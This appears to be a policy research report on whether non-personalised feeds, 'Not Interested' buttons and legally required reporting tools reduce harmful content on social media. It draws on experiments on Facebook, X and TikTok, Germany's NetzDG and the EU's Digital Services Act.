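Some families come to prefer a limit once adults impose it. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) describes pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds that included a curfew from 9pm to 7am and the complete removal of social media apps. Compliance with removal was high when the restriction was technically enforced, and many families continued it voluntarily after it ended, which suggests they had not been content before. However, teenagers under the curfew commonly used their apps more just before it began and early in the morning, and their daytime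 use hardly changed.

Visser (2026), in *Meta treft miljardenschikking in zaak over verslavende apps*, reports that Meta agreed in August to pay American states up to $16.68 billion and to introduce usage limits and stricter night-time blocks on Facebook and Instagram. These measures are closer to a curfew than to a reminder, but their effect will depend heavily on whether a teenager can get past a block as easily as typing 1234.

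## What happens when people are taken off the personalised feed?

Few people seem to choose a non-profiled feed, but several research teams have moved people to one, or to something close to it, and measured the effects. Researchers therefore know much more about what switching does than about how many people switch. People who switch usually spend less time on the platform, and their political attitudes hardly change. The effect on harmful content depends on the kind of feed and the kind of harm.

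### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Most later work starts from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how the experiment recruited American adults in August 2020 through an invitation at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feeds. Those who agreed were randomly assigned either their usual feed or one that showed the newest posts first. They also answered up to five surveys and shared data on their activity. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the number of volunteers at around 40,000. The treatment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

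The volunteers were already heavy users. On Facebook, those who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user. Those on the chronological feed spent 37% more than average, or about 21% less than the first group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram, the two groups spent 107% and 84% more than average, a difference of about 11%. The news report said that time fell by around half, probably because somebody compared 37 with 73.

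On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 69% and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. People saw more political content on both platforms. Posts from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the Facebook feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate sources made up the difference.

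Those figures are shares of the feed, and people spent less time on it. If views fell in proportion to time spent, the average user's total views of untrustworthy content rose by about a third (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34), and views of uncivil content fell by well over half.

None of this detectably changed how polarised people were, what they knew about the election or whether they voted. Iyer suggests this may be because three months is too short, or because the participants' friends were still on the algorithmic feed, so the posts those friends passed on had already been through Facebook's ranking.

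### Was the usual feed really usual?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that during the experiment, around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking algorithm to demote news from untrustworthy sources. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual. Using separate data from Meta on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the period from election day to March 2021.

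If the emergency measures caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed, they could explain part of the original result. If they had been active throughout the experiment, the chronological feed would have contained 29% more untrustworthy content than Facebook's normal feed, instead of 69% more. The drop overlapped with only about 50 of the experiment's 90 days, so the figure would be roughly 46%. After allowing for the time people no longer spent on Facebook, their total views of untrustworthy content would have risen by between 2% and 16%.

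This correction is rough because Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets by an outside service's ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. False claims about the election may also have surged in the same weeks, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% suggests. Still, the chronological feed probably contained more untrustworthy content than Facebook's normal feed, though by less than the paper reported.

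According to Courthouse News, the original researchers acknowledged that readers shouldn't apply their results to algorithms used outside the study period. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

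The label "untrustworthy" is also disputed. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that other researchers cannot properly replicate findings that rely on a platform's own classifiers. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) makes a similar objection to newer research on Facebook in 2020, which treated anything the fact-checking system missed as trustworthy. One estimate put the overall effect of unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines at 46 times that of the posts fact-checkers had flagged. If election news was at all similar, neither feed's true share of misleading content is known.

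The emergency measures are another alternative to the switch. They seem to have cut the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources by up to a quarter, without asking users to choose anything. Bagchi and colleagues cite Facebook employees who say the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth.

### Random posts in India

Kalra ran a much larger experiment. In February 2023 an Indian platform with about 200 million users replaced the ranked feed of 2 million randomly chosen people with random posts, and kept another 6 million on the ranked feed as a control group. Users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were taking part. Kalra analysed 231,814 of them, all Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. The random feed lasted until the end of 2023, but the main results cover its first month.

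The 35% fall in time was about 2.5 hours out of 7 over that month, or five minutes a day. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, so people must have spent less time on each one. If the platform earns money per advertisement shown, as Kalra's estimate of the lost revenue assumes, its loss is closer to 14% than to 35%.

Kalra identified toxic posts with Perspective, a Google tool that scores how likely a text is to make people leave a discussion. Users in the control group saw 19 toxic posts in the month, and treated users saw about 5 fewer, which is the 27% fall. Roughly half of that fall came from treated users viewing fewer posts of any kind. The toxic share of the posts they viewed fell by about 15% (0.73 ÷ 0.86 = 0.85).

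Among users whose feeds had contained the least toxic content, those switched to a random feed saw more of it than the control group did (13 toxic posts compared with 10). A random feed moves everyone towards the average, which is good for people who were seeing a lot of toxic posts but bad for those who had avoided them.

Sharing fell less than viewing. Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen it. (These figures are not quite consistent with the 27%, presumably because the 18% is calculated from a ratio for each user.) The smaller fall in sharing limits the benefit to other people, since users of this platform typically pass posts on through apps such as WhatsApp.

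Kalra's explanation is that people have fixed tastes and seek out what they like. Treated users did search more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of views, so searching cannot explain much. Someone who likes to forward a few such posts a week may simply forward a larger fraction of them when there are fewer to choose from.

To separate people's own tastes from the influence of the feed, Kalra uses a model in which

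toxic share of what a user forwards = (toxic share of the feed)^θ × (the user's own taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

If θ is 1, people forward toxic posts in the same proportion as they see them, and if θ is 0, they forward what they like regardless of what the feed contains. Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by 0.16%. Halving the toxic share of someone's feed would lower the toxic share of what they forward by only about 10% (0.5^0.16 = 0.90).

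The raw results suggest a much stronger response than 0.16, since 20% divided by 27% is 0.74, but they include the effect of people using the app less. The 0.16 depends on the model's assumptions, especially that tastes do not change and that the ordinary feed matched them exactly before the experiment. If it is about right, cleaning up a feed protects its reader far more than it changes what they share. Kalra's surveys of over 8,000 users are consistent with fixed tastes, as they found no difference in political attitudes between the treated and control groups and were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

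### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An algorithm could affect people's politics even if switching it off changes nothing, because its influence might last. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by moving some people onto the algorithmic feed and others off it. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

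| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 percentage points | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 (not significant) |

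Each column compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did, and people who had just switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, the chronological tab would have shown these users 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still follows a list of accounts that the algorithm helped to build.

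The finding that switching the personalised feed off had no effect is fairly solid, because 3,759 people were in that part of the experiment. The part that tested switching it on had only 1,206, and the data on whom they followed cover fewer than 600 of them. The two groups also differed from the start, since the people on the chronological feed had chosen it. The difference between the effects of switching off and switching on remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. The direction of the political effect is also specific to X in 2023.

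If the explanation is correct, a non-profiled feed should make the most difference to people who have never had a personalised one. That would be a reason to make it the default for new accounts rather than an option for long-time users, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### TikTok's European option

Few experiments have used a feed that a platform built for the DSA. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week field experiment with 612 TikTok users in the EU. One group used TikTok as normal and the other turned personalisation off, according to *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an earlier description of what appears to be the same project. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or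 on hostility between political camps.

A smaller study, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), followed 88 TikTok users through a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. On the less personalised feed, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control of their use, but enjoyed it less. The usage data came from screenshots, which is better than relying on memory, but everyone went through the two weeks in the same order and there was no control group. Some of the fall in use could have come from people watching their own habits for a second week.

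The benefit may last beyond the experiment. For *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, either to turn off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group did and thought worse of it, whereas those who had quit went back to their old level of use and had worse mental health.

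DSA Observatory reports that Meta changed its design for Dutch users in January 2026, but no comparable experiment on Meta's European feeds appears to be public.

### Three different replacements

Article 38 of the DSA rules out profiling but lets the platform decide how to order posts instead. The possible orderings differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to the others.

A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, and accounts that post more often take up more of it. On X, news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. This might also explain the extra untrustworthy content on Facebook, if the sources of that content post often. The algorithm can still influence a chronological feed, even if the user chose every account without its help. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content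 on social media* notes that people may learn to write the kind of post that the algorithm rewards, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too.

A random feed removes the user's choices as well as the platform's. Kalra's version was only partly random. The system gave each treated user an artificial taste profile close to the average user's and picked posts to match. Posts drawn at random from everything people upload would probably be less appealing, and might well cut use by more than 35%.

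TikTok chose a third design. Its non-profiled feed shows videos that are popular where the user lives and around the world, as Tubefilter (2023) reported when TikTok announced the option. This feed can still favour engaging videos, but it relies on what appeals to people in general instead of predicting what will appeal to each user. Many of those videos became popular because the personalised feed promoted them. The objective may therefore be much the same as before, but pursued with less information about each user.

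The closest estimate for a popularity feed comes from film and television. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) calculates that Netflix would lose 12% of its engagement if it recommended popular titles instead of personalised ones, and that its customers would watch a narrower range of titles. These are a model's predictions, which the researchers checked against a smaller experiment. People also choose a film more deliberately than they choose the next short video, so the effect on a short-video feed may differ.

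| Replacement feed | Platform | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Facebook | −21% of time |
| Chronological | Instagram | −11% of time |
| Chronological | X | −0.06 standard deviations of engagement (not significant) |
| Random, near average taste | Indian platform | −35% of time, −14% of posts viewed |
| Most popular titles | Netflix (model estimate) | −12% of engagement |

Users of the Indian platform rarely follow anyone, so they had no friends' posts to fall back on when the recommendations got worse. This may be why they cut their use the most. TikTok users also rely heavily on recommendations, which suggests a larger effect than on Facebook, but a feed of popular videos is more appealing than a random one. A 10% to 35% fall in use seems a reasonable guess for TikTok.

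### People who choose the feed

The experiments above all assigned people to a feed, but 24% of participants in the X study said they had already chosen the chronological feed before it began. This is far higher than the take-up of the opt-in controls on TikTok and Instagram. X showed the choice as a tab, and Twitter's feed was originally chronological, both of which may have raised the figure. The participants were active users in a survey panel, so the share among all users could be lower, but the result suggests that take-up of a non-profiled feed need not be around 1% if the option is easy to see.

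Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. They also used X slightly more often. They seem more like careful, well-informed users than people in trouble trying to get away from the personalised feed.

The left-hand column of the X table shows what happened when people who used the chronological feed lost that option. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, more than twice the change among people whom the researchers moved off the default feed, though with samples of this size the gap could be chance. Their political views also shifted. The chronological feed had apparently been making a real difference to the people who used it, which an experiment that only switches the algorithm off would not have detected.

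With a new default, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Kalra's users could not switch back to the ranked feed, and Gauthier and colleagues paid theirs not to, although about 15% of them admitted that they had not kept to the assigned feed most of the time. On a real platform, the users who most disliked the new feed would switch back, so the average fall among those who stayed would probably be smaller than in an experiment.

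### Where the time goes

Some of the time people save goes to other apps. According to Iyer, people on chronological feeds in the Meta experiment spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Over three months, this came to 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube, or about five minutes a day in total. Both apps have personalised feeds, so people moved part of their time from one company's optimizer to another's.

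The US government's antitrust case against Meta produced similar evidence. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, paid people to use Instagram or Facebook less and tracked what they did instead. *FTC v. Meta* reports that 18.9% of the time Instagram users gave up went to YouTube and 2.2% to Snapchat. Among Facebook users, the largest share, 9.3%, went to Google's Chrome browser. Meta had an interest in showing that it competes with YouTube, and being paid to cut down is different from getting a duller feed. But no single app took as much as a fifth of the time, so a good deal of the reduction may be a real drop in use rather than a switch to other apps.

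Displacement to other apps matters more for exposure to harmful content than for viewing time. In Kalra's experiment, the users who moved to other apps were those with the most toxic feeds, who cut their viewing by 23%. A regulator that counted toxic views only on the first platform would overstate the gain, possibly by a lot. A rule that covers every large platform, as Article 38 does, should reduce this problem, but only if people use the non-personalised option on all of them.

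### Which outcomes would improve

Wide use of non-profiled feeds would very probably reduce the time people spend on the platforms concerned. It would probably also reduce compulsive use, which is the Commission's complaint about TikTok's design. The TikTok and Douyin experiments agree on this, and the Douyin result suggests that the habit can stay weaker afterwards. But people enjoy the app less, at least at first. Total screen time would fall by less than any one platform's figures show.

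The effect on harmful content is less predictable. A chronological feed on Facebook would show users much less incivility but probably somewhat more misinformation. Showing random posts would reduce exposure to toxic content among the users who see the most of it and increase it among those who see the least. The largest benefit would likely go to people whose feeds have filled up with one kind of harmful video, because a feed that doesn't profile users can't serve them more of whatever they dwell on. This is the "rabbit hole" problem that the Commission has raised against TikTok. The people who chose X's chronological feed don't seem to be the ones who most need that protection, so an optional non-personalised feed might reach few of those who do, while making it the default might reach many more.

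Political attitudes are the outcome least likely to change. Turning off personalisation had no measurable effect on polarisation in experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and Douyin, but these experiments lasted between two weeks and three months, and the participants had already used personalised feeds for years.

It is still unclear whether TikTok's feed of popular videos shows users more or less harmful content than the personalised feed. The published results cover users' habits and feelings, but do not compare the videos in the two feeds. Researchers could make that comparison with test accounts, but TikTok could make it more accurately by using its own viewing records to publish the prevalence of harmful videos in each feed.

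## Do buttons for rejecting or reporting content change what circulates?

People who stay on the personalised feed can still object to single posts. They can press "Not Interested" to ask the platform to show them less of something, or report a post to ask the platform to check whether it breaks the law or the platform's rules and, if so, take it down. A rejection may never affect anyone else's feed, but one successful report can stop a post from circulating.

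### Rejecting videos on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested TikTok's rejection button with accounts they ran on simulated Android phones. The accounts had to share the same history and differ only in how they reacted to unwanted videos, so the researchers recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, then sent the same data for new accounts. In a check of this cloning method, four clones were offered about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

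The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. A run had three phases of 200 videos.

1. One account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through its main feed. It watched every video on the topic and skipped the rest within two seconds.
2. Clones of that account showed disinterest. Some skipped everything. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
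3. Half of the clones carried on as before, and the other half went back to watching the topic.

Personalisation was quick. By the end of the first phase, cooking and sports betting had each taken up 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. Accounts that skipped everything from the start got 8.5% cooking, 1.5% sports betting and 1.5% fitness.

In a preliminary test with cooking alone, clones that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking over the next 200 videos. Those that skipped them got 16%, and those that pressed "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from an account with no history. Compared with watching, skipping cut cooking videos by 48% and the button cut them by 84%. Each account using the button pressed it only about ten times, since 4.75% of 200 is about ten.

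The full experiment was less clear-cut.

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A topic "returned" if an account that had resumed watching it got significantly more of it than a twin account that was still rejecting it. Topics returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after using the button. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so the button's effect probably lasts longer than the effect of skipping. Five runs per topic are too few to compare the topics.

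Whether it is a fault for a rejected topic to return depends on the user. Someone who starts watching cooking videos to the end again has probably changed their mind about cooking, but someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches betting videos on a bad evening may not have changed theirs. TikTok's ranking seems to use a rejection as evidence of what the user will watch, and later viewing can outweigh it. A setting that blocked betting videos until the user turned it off would better protect the person trying to stop gambling.

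Real users may also get less from the button than these accounts did. They first have to find it, either in the "Share" menu or by long-pressing the video. They are unlikely to reject every video on a topic, and their viewing histories may go back years. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who complain that the button does nothing, because a statistically significant change can still be smaller than users expect.

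An older YouTube study with real people found much weaker effects. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation gave 22,722 volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of several signals, or no signal for a control group. Compared with the control group, "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, a dislike 12%, removing the video from the watch history 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers.

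The two studies measured different things on different platforms four years apart, so 11% and 84% are not estimates of the same effect. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that a rejection has less effect when it is weighed against a long watch history. In the YouTube results, the strongest control was the one for rejecting a channel, which YouTube could simply exclude. That control depended least on how the recommender determines similarity.

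### Avoiding mental-health videos

Many people never look for a button and scroll past what they don't want. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested how well this works for mental-health videos on TikTok. The study ran 30 new accounts from American internet addresses during the first week of January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day. A language model judged which videos concerned mental health, and the account watched those for longer, skipped them, or treated all videos alike.

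| Behaviour | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them for longer | 45% | 22.5% |
| Treated all videos alike | 16–20% | 16.0% |
| Skipped them | 11–13% | 10.3% |

Skipping roughly halved the share of potentially harmful videos compared with watching. The opening search mattered less. It hardly changed how many mental-health videos an account got, although accounts that had searched for help got fewer harmful ones. Accounts that skipped these videos all week still got some.

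The paper also reports that in the main feed alone, the harmful share falls from 42.4% to 8.5%. These figures and the ones that include searches can't both be right, because searches supplied only 14 of the roughly 294 videos each account saw. Leaving them out could not nearly double the share for the accounts that watched. The halving found with searches included is the safer estimate.

Between 98.5% and 100% of sessions included at least one potentially harmful video. This follows from the averages. If 10.3% of videos are potentially harmful, the chance of seeing none in a session of 40 is 0.897 to the power of 40, or about 1.3%. A platform would have to cut the share to about 0.1% for 95% of 40-video sessions to contain none.

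The label is also broad. Its two largest categories were "toxic positivity", which tells people in distress to cheer up, and unfounded self-diagnosis, but it also included videos about suicide and self-harm. The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of a human who checked 100 videos. Jamie and colleagues reasonably put more weight on the differences between behaviours than on the levels.

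The accounts never pressed "Not Interested". They watched each video for about seven seconds before skipping it, and TikTok may have treated that viewing time as mild interest. Pressing the button might well have worked better than skipping, but a person in distress would find it harder to reject the videos that hold their attention than to reject recipe videos.

### From one feed to everyone's

These experiments show that an individual can change their own feed. The effect on what circulates overall also depends on how many people use the button, and the available figures differ widely. The American lawsuits put take-up of Instagram's "Not Interested" button at 0.029%, or possibly 2.9%. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, about 29% of sampled users gave negative feedback at least once in a month, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

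The Kuaishou figure counts reports as well as rejections. These users had many chances to do either, since a typical user in the data watched 4,623 videos that month. Interviews and surveys suggest that people know the rejection button better than the alternatives. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to steer their recommendations, 21 participants said they marked posts as "Not interested", but only two mentioned blocking a user.

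If 0.029% of people used the button, as on Instagram, and it cut what they saw of an unwanted topic by 84%, as in the cooking test, total views of that topic would fall by 0.02%. If 29% of people used it but it prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, as on YouTube, the fall would be about 3%. Both calculations mix platforms and assume that the people who reject a topic would otherwise have seen an average amount of it. Even a 3% fall is small compared with the reduction one determined person can get from the button, and the rejected videos remain available to everyone else.

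A platform could also use rejections to filter other recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* proposes doing this with a method called conformal risk control. The platform sets a limit on the average share of recommendations that users reject, say 1%. A model predicts how likely a user is to reject each candidate, and the platform filters out candidates that score above a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff using past feedback held back from training, so that the average rejection rate stays under the limit. The guarantee holds only on average and only while users and videos resemble those in the held-back data, and it covers only what people take the trouble to reject.

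Rejections would then set a limit on the engagement ranking, instead of being a rare signal among millions of views. In its November 2026 findings against TikTok, the Commission also asks for explicit signals to carry more weight. Either change would be made to the ranking system.

### Germany's hidden form

Reporting has a longer legal history. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018 and applied to social networks with more than two million users in the country. These networks had to give users a way to report illegal posts, remove clearly illegal ones within 24 hours of a report, and publish figures on complaints twice a year. Fines could reach €50 million.

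Facebook kept its NetzDG form separate from the ordinary flagging menu, so users had to open it through the Help Center rather than from the post they wanted to report (Library of Congress, 2019). In the second half of 2018, Facebook received 500 complaints through the form, covering 1,048 items, and deleted or blocked 369 posts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Twitter and YouTube, which had built the option into their normal reporting menus, each received more than 200,000 complaints in half a year.

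Germany's Federal Office of Justice concluded that Facebook's form for reporting illegal posts was "too hidden" and that the company was steering people who wanted to report crimes into its standard channel. Facebook's published figures therefore covered only a fraction of the complaints about illegal posts. In July 2019 the office fined the company €2 million for under-reporting them, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019).

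The office fined Facebook for an incomplete report and did not need to show how much illegal content Germans were seeing. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, explain that regulators could penalise systematic failures in handling complaints but not single wrong decisions, because legislators feared that platforms would otherwise delete anything doubtful. By September 2021, Facebook was still the only company with a legally effective NetzDG fine. Andres and Slivko put it at €5 million, which presumably includes a later penalty.

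### Did the German law reduce hate?

Andres and Slivko compared followers of the far-right AfD on Twitter in Germany with followers of the similar FPÖ in Austria, where NetzDG did not apply. They scored 1,337 users' tweets with Perspective, the Google tool that Kalra also used. In Germany, the number of original hateful tweets about migration and related topics fell by 10% relative to Austria, or about one tweet per user every two months. The average intensity of hate fell by two percentage points. Tweets about other subjects did not change, so a general shift in tone is an unlikely explanation.

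One fewer hateful tweet in two months is a small change, but each had been retweeted four times on average, so preventing one keeps about five out of circulation. The researchers also found some effect on users outside Germany, who formed the comparison group, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied 811,332 German tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the word for "refugee". Relative to other users, the quarter who had been most toxic before the law became 19% less toxic, and AfD followers became 5% less toxic. Part of the 19% may be regression to the mean, because people selected for unusually toxic tweets tend to look milder later with or without a new law. The AfD estimate doesn't have this problem, since those users were selected by whom they followed, and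 it is closer to the result from Austria.

The same study found that municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD followers on Facebook had 1% fewer anti-refugee incidents after the law. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which suggests that the law made group attacks harder to organise. Attitudes towards refugees in a large household survey did not improve. A separate comparison with 21 other countries put the reduction at about 250 hate crimes a year, but it estimated what would have happened in Germany without the law by combining data from countries that count hate crimes differently.

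NetzDG thus seems to have produced a measurable shift across many users, which few interface changes have done. But it combined a button with a deadline and the threat of a large fine, and neither study can separate their effects. Twitter's button was also hard to use. Users had to pick the option naming the law, choose the paragraph of the criminal code that the tweet had broken, and acknowledge that a false report violated Twitter's rules. Andres and Slivko also point out that a hateful tweet read only by like-minded people may never be reported. Some of the effect could have come from users who toned down their posts for fear of removal, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues could collect only tweets that were still online.

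Facebook's figures make the button an even less likely explanation for the fall in attacks. Its 369 removals in half a year were too few to matter much across Germany, yet the study links the fall to places with many AfD followers on Facebook. If that link is real, Facebook's ordinary moderation probably explains it. Companies usually checked a reported post against their own rules first and considered German law only if the post passed, so the law could lead Facebook to moderate more without those removals appearing in its NetzDG figures.

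The study found no sign that users avoided controversial subjects, and the number of people visiting the affected platforms rose by about 8%. Still, Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that deleting posts can distort online debate. They suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead, which would raise questions about who is speaking.

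### From Article 16 to two clicks

The DSA took over most of NetzDG's role in 2024. Article 16 keeps the duty to offer an easy reporting tool but drops the 24-hour deadline. Platforms must decide on reports in a timely and careful way and tell the person who reported the content what they decided. Under the article, a report clear enough to show that a post is illegal also counts as notice to the platform, which can lose its protection from liability if it then does nothing.

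Six years after the German fine, regulators raised much the same complaint about the same company, Meta. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not give users a simple way to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and deceptive design in Meta's reporting process, which could confuse or discourage people, and to an appeals process that did not let users explain their reasons or attach evidence. Ireland's media regulator had passed on dozens of complaints from users. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools to comply.

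Meta then offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them binding, with four months to carry them out. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes the tools as a protection for freedom of expression that also helps to limit exposure to illegal content. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) lists what will change:

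- Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, compared with 11 to 20 now.
- The form will fill in details such as the user's name and the post's address, and will offer common categories such as fraud instead of asking for a legal explanation.
- Meta will separate reports of illegal content clearly from reports about its own rules, and drop wording that urges people to consult a lawyer first.
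- People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

Requiring fewer clicks could greatly increase the number of reports. If one person in ten gave up at each click (an invented rate), 31% would finish an 11-click process and 12% would finish a 20-click process, but 81% would finish a two-click process. Cutting either longer process to two clicks would produce about 2.6 to 6.7 times as many completed reports, before counting people who currently don't try.

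None of the listed commitments sets a target for how much illegal content people see. A Commission spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the aim of the DSA was "a change in design and behaviour". The design will change by the end of March 2027. To show a change in exposure, Meta would have to publish the number of reports before and after the design change, the share it upheld, how many views the posts had by then, and what happened to illegal content that nobody reported.

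### Who finds the posts that platforms remove?

Large platforms now find most of the content they remove without user reports. Meta states that in early 2025, its systems detected 96% to 99% of the content it acted on in two categories before any user reported it. Even if Meta upheld five times as many user reports in either category, and every additional report concerned a post it would otherwise have missed, total removals would rise by only 4% to 16%.

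This figure, the proactive rate, is the share of removed posts that the platform found first. It is easy to misread because it excludes posts that the platform never removed. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 illegal posts and removes 1,000 of them, 970 found by its software and 30 reported by users. Its proactive rate is 97%, but 90% of the illegal posts are still up. If a worse reporting button cut the 30 reports to 10, the platform would remove fewer posts, but its proactive rate would rise to about 99%.

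People also leave most bad experiences unreported. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked for Instagram as a consultant, estimated in an October 2021 letter to Mark Zuckerberg that about half of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week. He estimated that they reported about 1% of those experiences and that Instagram took down about 2% of what they reported. By those figures, Instagram removed the content behind roughly one bad experience in 5,000. Much of the remaining content probably didn't break any rule, so even a perfect reporting system would not have removed it.

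### Removals and prevalence

Removal counts are the most common evidence in platforms' transparency reports, but they can't show whether users see less harmful content. That depends on how many harmful posts people upload, how many views each gets before the platform removes it, and how many views the missed posts get.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts uploaded | 2 million | 5 million |
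| Posts removed, after 100 views each | 1 million | 3 million |
| Posts missed, with 1,000 views each | 1 million | 2 million |
| Views of harmful posts | 1.1 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Prevalence, out of 1 trillion views | 0.11% | 0.23% |

Removals triple and the platform catches 60% of harmful posts instead of 50%, yet prevalence more than doubles. Prevalence can also fall without more removals. If the platform in year 1 ranked posts so that the missed ones got 100 views each instead of 1,000, prevalence would fall to 0.02%. A change to the ranking can therefore reduce prevalence more than a reporting button can, even if it doesn't identify which posts are illegal.

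In early 2025, Meta removed less content while the prevalence of some violating content on Facebook rose. In January, the company loosened several content rules and stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations. According to an analysis by WIRED, it removed about a third fewer items in the first quarter than in the quarter before. Meta's integrity report put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%, up from 0.06–0.07%, and that of violent and graphic content at about 0.09%, up from 0.06–0.07%. Both shares are small, but the second rose by more than a third. The drop in removals does not by itself show that Facebook had become cleaner or that Meta had stopped enforcing its rules. The prevalence figures are not fully comparable over time either, because looser rules change what counts as a violation.

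Meta calculates prevalence by drawing a sample of views and having reviewers label the content. Outsiders can't easily repeat this, because they have no list of views to sample from and would need a very large sample. With simple random sampling, reliably detecting a fall from 0.07% to 0.06% takes about a million labelled views before the change and another million after it. Platforms can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from views of content their software flags as a likely violation, but that requires access to their data.

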